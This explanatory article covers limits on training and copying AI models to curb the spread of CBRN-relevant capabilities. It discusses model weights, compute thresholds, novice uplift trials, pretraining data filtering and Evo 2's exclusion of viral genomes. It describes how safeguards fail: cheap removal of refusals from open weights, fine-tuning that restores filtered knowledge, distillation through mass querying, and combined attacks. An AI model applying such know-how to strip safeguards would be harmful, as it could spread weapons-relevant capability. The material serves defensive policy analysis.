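# Controlling the creation and copying of AI models to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities

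## How dangerous capabilities spread and where controls can act

Controls on the creation and copying of AI models are laws, company rules and technical measures that limit who may train certain models and who may hold copies of them. They mostly concern large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few specialised models of biology. Supporters of such controls worry above all that a model could help someone obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. States already try to keep these weapons from spreading by restricting materials and equipment, and the scarcity of trained people also limits their spread, though no one intended it to. A capable model might relieve that scarcity. Because a model is a computer file, someone with one copy can make a thousand more for almost no money. Proliferation, the spread of a capability to more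 actors by whatever route, is therefore hard to slow once it has begun.

### Weights and copies

A language model consists of a fairly short program, often public, and a very large set of numbers called weights. The model acquires its weights in training, and they determine how it responds. Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published for anyone to download, has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which a phone could store. A copy is a complete set of the weights in one place. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

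Developers produce weights in stages. The first, pretraining, usually takes most of the computation. A training program runs the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Most of what a model contains about chemistry or virology enters at this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and an outsider with a copy of the weights can use it to specialise the model or change its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to obtain answers or actions.

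Some of the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help are trained into its weights, as a tendency to refuse, and others are separate filters that the provider runs on requests and answers. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, sells two products built on the same weights. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with them in September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Someone who stole the weights would have the full capability of both products without the provider's filters.

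### Five routes

An actor can gain access to a dangerous capability in five ways. The most direct is to get a copy of a model that already has it, by downloading the weights if the developer has published them (an open-weight model) or by stealing them if not. Developers control this route by deciding whether to publish the weights and by securing their servers, and a state can require companies to get a licence before sending weights abroad.

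An actor who trains a model from scratch does not need a copy of an existing one, but does need data, skilled staff and a great many chips. Governments can regulate training by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, but this control depends on their cooperation.

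It is much cheaper to fine-tune a weaker model on specialised data until it gains the missing ability. To counter this, developers seek to make models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards or gaps in knowledge survive further training by someone who has the weights. Those who hold hazardous data can restrict it to vetted researchers, and lawmakers can treat a heavily modified model as a new one and impose duties on whoever modified it.

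Distillation transfers some of a strong model's abilities to another model without requiring a copy of the strong model. The actor sends large numbers of requests to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers so that users never receive the weights, and trains another model on the answers. Providers respond by checking who their customers are, capping use and watching for traffic that looks like mass collection.

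The last route is to ask a hosted model for help. Providers counter this with safeguards and managed access, in which they give the less restricted version of the model only to vetted users for approved purposes, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1.

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, address only some of the ways dangerous capabilities spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve of them and distinguishes containment measures, which protect weights from theft, from deployment measures such as filters and monitoring, which protect against misuse. A company can apply these measures only to its own models, so controlling other people's training runs is left to governments.

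An actor blocked from one route to a capability will still want it and may find another route open. In October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, said a study by her team had found that several open-weight models were quite comparable in capability to the best models overall, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If that holds for the tasks that matter, strict filters on a hosted model are most effective against people who lack the skill or hardware to run their own.

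Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argued that rules built around large, visible computing clusters rest on the assumption that training dangerous models will continue to require them. He listed five developments that could make that assumption false: small models, hidden models, models that users augment after training, training spread over scattered machines, and open weights. He cited one estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months (95% interval 5.3 to 13 months), and another that the cost of training to a fixed level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At the central rate, efficiency alone would give a factor of about 140 over that time, so the larger figure presumably also includes cheaper hardware. Kembery warned that this progress might reach a limit.

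Partial controls are still useful because switching to another route takes money, skill or months of work, or results in a worse model, and many people will not switch. The routes are also connected. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone download and fine-tune it, and a hosted model with loose account checks can be used for distillation. A control that acts near the source therefore protects more than the route it targets.

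### How much computation training takes

Rules on training runs need a measure of their size. The usual one is the total number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the usual estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on software that reads lips, explains the 6. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. Two and four make six.

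*UberWeb* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses a unit that is easier to picture, the petaflop-day, which is the number of operations hardware performs in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate for Qwen3-8B is about 20,000 petaflop-days, or twenty days of work for a thousand processors that each sustain that speed.

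Copying seems to take far less compute than pretraining. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 16 billion operations per token for the same model, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly a hundred-billionth of the compute used in the training run. Fine-tuning on, say, 100 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 360,000 times less than pretraining. A compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary research will be far too high to cover either activity, so regulators need another way to control them.

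The formula is a convention, and applying it requires choices. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. *UberWeb* counts only the active ones, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would make the figure about thirty times higher, so legislators who set a threshold have to specify which count applies. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model generates answers and the training program reinforces the better ones. It has to be counted separately, and a developer who reported only pretraining would omit it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another by a reference model to evaluate them, and the usual training computation. The total is about ten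 operations per parameter per token, compared with six for pretraining.

### What counts as a CBRN-relevant capability

A CBRN-relevant capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Whether the help is material is hard to judge because it depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the other resources they have.

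Developers set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines two, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one.

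Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared the wording of five companies' frameworks and of guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. Amazon, whose staff led the study, refers to a non-expert who could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The researchers found no other explicit reliability requirement for CBRN in the six documents. OpenAI's text concerns novices, while Google DeepMind's includes actors with moderate resources. Meta measures uplift against textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Because that baseline rises as the models already in circulation improve, the measured uplift from a new model can shrink even while what a novice can do keeps growing.

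Much of the wording is also vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25% on how well they define the risk a company will tolerate, and found thresholds that use words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

Whatever the definition, a model can contain many correct facts and give little uplift. Guerra called getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway. The attacker still has to acquire materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The facts may also be in textbooks already. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited technical education write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with a search engine and some with an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the assisted biological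 plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but the plans improved enough to count as material uplift only in the radiological domain.

An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for older plans revised with it. Chemical plans improved in operational respects when revised, but not enough to meet this standard. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

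### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

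Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but we can conclude fairly little from this, because the data are about as compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to a quarter as with models multiplying them by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

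The intermediate results, however, favor the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the model group. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the main analysis had turned out too weak. They estimated that assistance multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these models and participants, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

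The models helped novices little, even though OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This is partly because the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, errors that an expert can discard but a novice is badly placed to notice. Some of the skill is also manual and visual, such as keeping a culture sterile or seeing that cells look sick, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Over the weeks, the group with models lost faith in their help, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

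The trial may overstate or understate how much models would help a real attacker. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. A determined person with a year to spare might get much more out of the same tools. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, a senior author on the trial acknowledged that such trials may underestimate real-world capability and noted that this one covered only novices. Finding out whether models help teams of experts design something new would take a much harder study.

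### What developers said of stronger models

Models have improved since that summer. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. On two long exercises in acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872; Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The company conceded that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as though it does. The resulting protections, which include real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights, all depend on Anthropic holding every copy.

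CB-2 was a closer call. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and generally stronger model, on some of the automated biology tests, and Anthropic ran no studies with human participants for it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 partly because of a small experiment in which a model had a day and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. This result is informative about Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, but over-checking is a weak barrier to dangerous capabilities because it seems like a fault a developer could train away.

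In September, Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. An outside review by MCNAIR noted that this judgment depends heavily on evaluations run by people, which other researchers cannot easily repeat. Anthropic judged, also with stated uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to actors who otherwise lack the ability.

These judgements are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what novices completed in the laboratory with the models of mid-2025, while Anthropic decided, mostly from tests of the models themselves, when to act as if the danger were real. However, inferring from a virology score of 0.59 that a novice would succeed in a laboratory assumes a link that the trial did not find. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in what it decides about its own product.

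### Delay and reversibility

Hardly any control stops everyone permanently, so it is useful to consider how long a control delays a given actor. That delay varies enormously. Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone individual but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

A ban on large training runs might leave an actor with a tenth of the computation that a capability now requires. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, as in the estimate Kembery cited, the actor would catch up in roughly 28 months, or between 18 and 43 months across the estimate's interval. That trend describes language models in general and may not apply to virology. The delay is also shorter if a suitable open-weight model appears first, so the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best hosted ones limits the ban's benefit. The value of the delay depends on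 whether anyone uses it, for instance to screen more DNA orders or improve outbreak detection.

The other measure is whether a failure can be reversed. If a provider learns that its hosted model helps people more than it thought, it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, although it cannot take back advice already given. METR's commentary therefore proposes running a thorough laboratory trial about twice a year and tolerating somewhat more risk in between, provided that the chance of misuse is low and the release can be rolled back. Published or stolen weights cannot be rolled back, because the developer cannot recall the copies. After distillation, the provider can close the accounts that collected the answers, but the model trained on those answers remains.

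Decisions that can be reversed also need less evidence. A provider can act on an interval as wide as 0.24 to 2.62 if it can still tighten its safeguards next month. Publishing weights is riskier under the same uncertainty, because the developer has to decide before the interval has been narrowed and cannot recall them afterwards.

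## Leaving hazardous biology out of training data: the Deep Ignorance experiments

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them, but they can choose its training data beforehand. If that data contains nothing about a hazardous subject, someone who removes the model's trained refusals should get very little information about the subject from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on dangerous biology, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

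Deep Ignorance studied "proxy" knowledge rather than weapons recipes. Proxy knowledge means facts about virology and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need. The researchers tested for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts.

### Screening the text

Hundreds of millions of documents are too many for experts to read, and running a large model over all of them would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore designed a two-stage screen. They first had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on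 198,184 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was hazardous, and the researchers removed those above a set threshold.

Running the classifier took only an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model, because word matching settles most cases. But the filter also removes a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier's precision is 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

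Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of instructional and specialised material. Training one model took roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/75 of the estimate for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers trained one model on all the data. For a second, they removed every document caught by the keyword screen, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. For a third, they filtered the first phase the same way, but in the last phase they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the screen had caught, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. Most of the filtering for both models was therefore keyword matching. The researchers repeated a little text in the filtered models' training so that all three models trained on the same number of tokens.

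### What the filtered models knew

The models' ignorance was hard to measure. Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had trained their models only until they scored 50% on this test, barely better than that, so they made two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

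The filtered models scored at about chance on the version without answer options. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but not as low as models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had only minor effects on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension, 53 subjects outside biology, and high-school and college biology.

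The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-biology tests. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Teaching the knowledge back

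Filtering would do little for the safety of open-weight models if a few minutes of fine-tuning could reverse its effects, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the kind of text they had removed. This training ran for about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens, and the models substantially resisted it throughout. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had generally failed within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. Circuit breaking failed even under further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

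This is probably because safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time. EleutherAI argued in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where users reach a model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

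The filtered models were vulnerable when researchers tampered with their internal activity instead of their weights. This raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores on the version without answer options, so the gains may have come from general test-taking tricks.

In absolute terms, the resistance is modest. The retraining used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took some 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. A state weapons programme presumably has such material already, so filtering would mostly hinder people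 without state backing.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, written to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave better protection across the attacks than either alone. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

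A model with a search tool can fetch the text that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, because a person could run the same search. That argument is persuasive for their test, where the abstract contained the answer, but less so for a model that can read a hundred papers, notice where they conflict and adapt a method to the equipment at hand. Few novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues got far with the internet alone, so being able to find text does not mean being able to use it. The models of mid-2025 did not visibly help novices use what they found, but a stronger model might, and filtering its training data would do little to prevent this if the papers are online.

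The same property could be useful for a hosted model, because a provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users.

### Anthropic's experiment and the work of 2026

In the same month, researchers at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a similar experiment covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. They reported that filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Because the unfiltered model was already close to guessing, the result is little evidence of how filtering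 would affect a strong model. The team also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

In the Deep Ignorance experiments, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large model instructed to flag violations of a written policy. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly *higher* on questions about hazardous biology than one trained without any filtering. The artificial documents may have been a poor guide to real ones. A smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, worked better by itself.

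Later work tried to filter smaller pieces of text than whole documents. If a page about farming contains one sentence on a pathogen, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classified individual tokens instead. During training, they either ignored the flagged tokens when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a blank marker. They could not afford models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology.

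With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no measurable effect on other subjects. Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, whereas after document filtering the model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

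An attacker can close the gap by fine-tuning on medical text, which takes far less than making up that factor of 7,000. In the same models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU. Shilov and colleagues found a wider gap between document filtering and RMU in a small model trained on Wikipedia, where relearning biology took 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering and 13 million after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues claimed that filtering had more than a tenfold advantage over the other safeguards they tried. All three studies put filtering ahead, but they used different models, subjects and comparison safeguards, so it is hard to say which figure would apply to a commercial model.

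Filtering also fails where labels are wrong or missing, and Shilov and colleagues mainly tested a method for avoiding this problem. They reserved a small part of the network for the hazardous subject, let labelled text on that subject change only that part, and deleted the part after training. What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text also tends to be stored there. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as after their stricter filter, but the method made training on everything else 6% less efficient.

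Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four such removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run then yields 16 versions of the model, where filtering would require a separate run for each. They scored removal with a ratio:

compute ratio = computation at which the unfiltered model reached the same prediction error ÷ its total training computation

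A ratio of 1 means that nothing was removed. When all the training data was labeled, the modules and filtering removed about the same amount. When only half was labeled, the ratio was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with the modules. Both methods also removed more as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models seemed more resistant to retraining too, but Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens for that attack at every size, so larger models faced a smaller attack relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford continued the attack until it succeeded and found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training computation.

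The largest model in these scaling studies is smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and it is uncertain whether the trends hold at the size of commercial models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* called filtering "a blunt instrument" and said that the company had not applied the modules to any Claude model and might never do so.

The options are worse for models that already exist, because the approach in *Deep Ignorance* required training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge within a finished model into sub-networks that a developer can delete. The measure of knowledge left in the original sub-networks fell to 64.3%, compared with 68.4% for a simpler version of the method, so much of the knowledge was not moved.

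### Filtering as a condition of creating a model

If a government allowed developers to train or publish large models only if they filtered the data, the filtering would add about 1% to the computation needed for training, on the figures from *Deep Ignorance*. Deciding what to exclude would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test as their target and acknowledged that real deployments would need carefully drawn boundaries. If a regulator published a detailed list of excluded topics, the list would point attackers towards those topics and need constant revision.

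A rule could instead require a result, such as a chance-level score on a secret test after a fixed amount of hostile fine-tuning. This seems better, because developers could choose their own methods and an inspector with access to the weights could check the outcome. But a single score can be badly misleading. On one test, choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. A developer under pressure might also filter out what the test covers and little else.

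Secrecy around pretraining is an obstacle to inspecting the data directly. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had said precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged success. Filtering also creates a hazard, because whoever runs the filter ends up with a concentrated collection of the most dangerous text. O'Brien's team released its models and code but withheld the removed documents.

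The harm to legitimate biology is less certain than the good general scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because those subjects overlap with the hazardous ones, so they did not measure what a virologist would lose. Vaccine research needs much of the same knowledge as weapons research, and a filter broad enough to make a strong model useless to an attacker might make it nearly useless to a vaccine researcher. The problem is worse for developers of specialised biological models, whose preferred safeguard has been filtering, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

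This tradeoff is easier to accept for open-weight models. Their developers cannot monitor use or rely on trained refusals, and most people who download a general model do not need advanced virology. A hosted model has other protections, and its provider can offer a fuller version to vetted scientists. A rule that required filtering only for open-weight models would therefore sacrifice less scientific usefulness for the protection it provides, but it would not affect the unfiltered models already in circulation.

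Even a perfect filter might fail to keep a model ignorant if the model can infer what it never read. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question and cites studies in which language models inferred general facts from scattered pieces of training data. Rathi and Radford recall that early models picked up some French from stray phrases in English text. The widening gaps found by Roland and colleagues are mild evidence against this kind of inference, but they measured how well models predict text and did not test models trained to reason at length, which are the most likely to infer the missing information.

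Whether a model can work out filtered knowledge by reasoning probably depends on the kind of knowledge. It can't deduce what a particular mutation does to a particular virus if that could only be discovered by experiment. The order of steps in a procedure, or the usual reason a culture fails, seems much easier to reconstruct from ordinary biology. Troubleshooting is a large part of what a novice lacks, so a filter that removes only the rare facts may leave much of the uplift in place.

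This also helps explain why filtering suits biology better than cyber offence. Filtering for toxic language has not produced durable safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Hazardous virology fits that description fairly well, but hacking fits it badly. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a model gets that skill from the code and technical writing that make it a good programmer. A model that can run code can also test an attack and correct it within seconds, while a mistake in virology may take weeks of laboratory work to discover.

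Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity about as cleanly as their other subjects, but their cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, and they measured how well the model predicted more such papers. General programming code stayed in the core of the model. Removing the cybersecurity module would leave the model with less knowledge of the security literature, but they did not test whether it would also make the model worse at breaking into computers.

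## Leaving virus genomes out of a biological model: Evo 2

A model can learn biology from genomes as well as from text. Biological foundation models are large models pretrained on DNA, proteins or other biological data and then adapted to many tasks. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, tried to make it safer to publish by leaving the genomes of many viruses out of its training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues left out hazardous text when training their language models.

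Evo 2 takes a stretch of DNA and returns either more DNA or a number expressing how probable the stretch is. It cannot hold a conversation, so the user has to know what to do with the result. By itself, it would have been of little use to the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) expected misuse of such tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. They were concerned that these groups might design a pathogen worse than any known one. At the time, there was no public record of anyone using the tools to cause harm.

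Language models may eventually supply some of the missing expertise. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, covers risks that may be greater when an AI agent (a language model that can plan and use other software) works with a biological tool than when either is used alone. For instance, an agent might run a model like Evo 2 for someone who could not use it without help.

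### What Evo 2 does

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from three Californian universities. Training took several months on more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The full version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of which is a single nucleotide, one of the four building blocks of DNA. Most of the training data came from eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The rest came mainly from bacteria and other microbes.

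Evo 2 is trained like a chatbot, except that it predicts the next nucleotide instead of the next word. This teaches it something about biology because evolution tends to weed out mutations that break important genes. A model trained on many intact versions of a gene therefore assigns a low probability to a sequence with such a mutation. To score a mutation, researchers compare the probability that Evo 2 assigns to the sequence with and without it. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that earlier protein models learned only from the roughly 2% of human DNA that codes for proteins. Evo 2 covers the rest as well.

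Arc reported that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate in telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. In the preprint describing the model, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found that three other models were better at judging single-letter mutations in protein-coding DNA. Evo 2 did best on non-coding DNA.

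The model can also write DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post from March 2026, reports that researchers fine-tuned the model to design phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. They tested 285 designs in the laboratory, and 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria. The phage genome has only 11 genes, yet 94% of the designs failed, so a designer needs a laboratory that can build and test hundreds of candidates.

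### The missing viruses

Brixi and colleagues kept phage genomes in the training data but excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes. This excludes many more viruses than the ones dangerous to humans, presumably because a model could learn a lot about a human virus from its relatives in other animals. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the senior researchers, told The New York Times (2026). An outside commentator in the same article called the precaution commendable, since developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing."

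The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, meaning it was bad at predicting the next nucleotide. They also compared its scores with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans, and found no correlation. For bacterial and human proteins, the same method was competitive with the best protein models. When they tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, its output matched the real sequences about as closely as expected by chance.

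This is fairly good evidence about the model as released. The results agree across prediction, scoring and generation, and unlike the multiple-choice tests in *Deep Ignorance*, these tests had no answer options to guess from. But the developers ran the tests themselves, and the tests measure only Evo 2's abilities before any further training. The exclusion is also narrower than Arc's announcement suggests. The announcement refers to "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but the preprint describes excluding only viruses.

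Like filtering text, leaving out virus genomes makes a model less useful to scientists who work on the excluded subject. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety among the reasons models such as Evo have had limited use in virology, and introduces LucaVirus, a model built for studying viruses. Arc's choice did not bind other developers, including LucaVirus's.

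Other developers have made different choices. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the public version of the protein model ESM3 left out viral sequences and certain regulated pathogens, and the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, refuses requests about certain viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer is itself a model of viruses, and its developers kept their viral data and judged the risk low. They pointed out that only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans and that the model works at the level of whole proteins, which is too coarse for fine changes to a genome. These reasons are sensible, but the developers were assessing their own model.

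Most developers report no precautions. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models from the leading companies, which the survey also counts. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or fewer than twenty models, and developers had filtered the training data for only about a third of those. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release.

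The figures probably make the field look more careless than it is. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules, and many of these may need no safeguards. Some developers may also have taken precautions without documenting them. But some of the surveyed models predict properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, and a lack of safeguards is harder to excuse for these. Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from the public version of its database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest.

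### What the release of the weights changes

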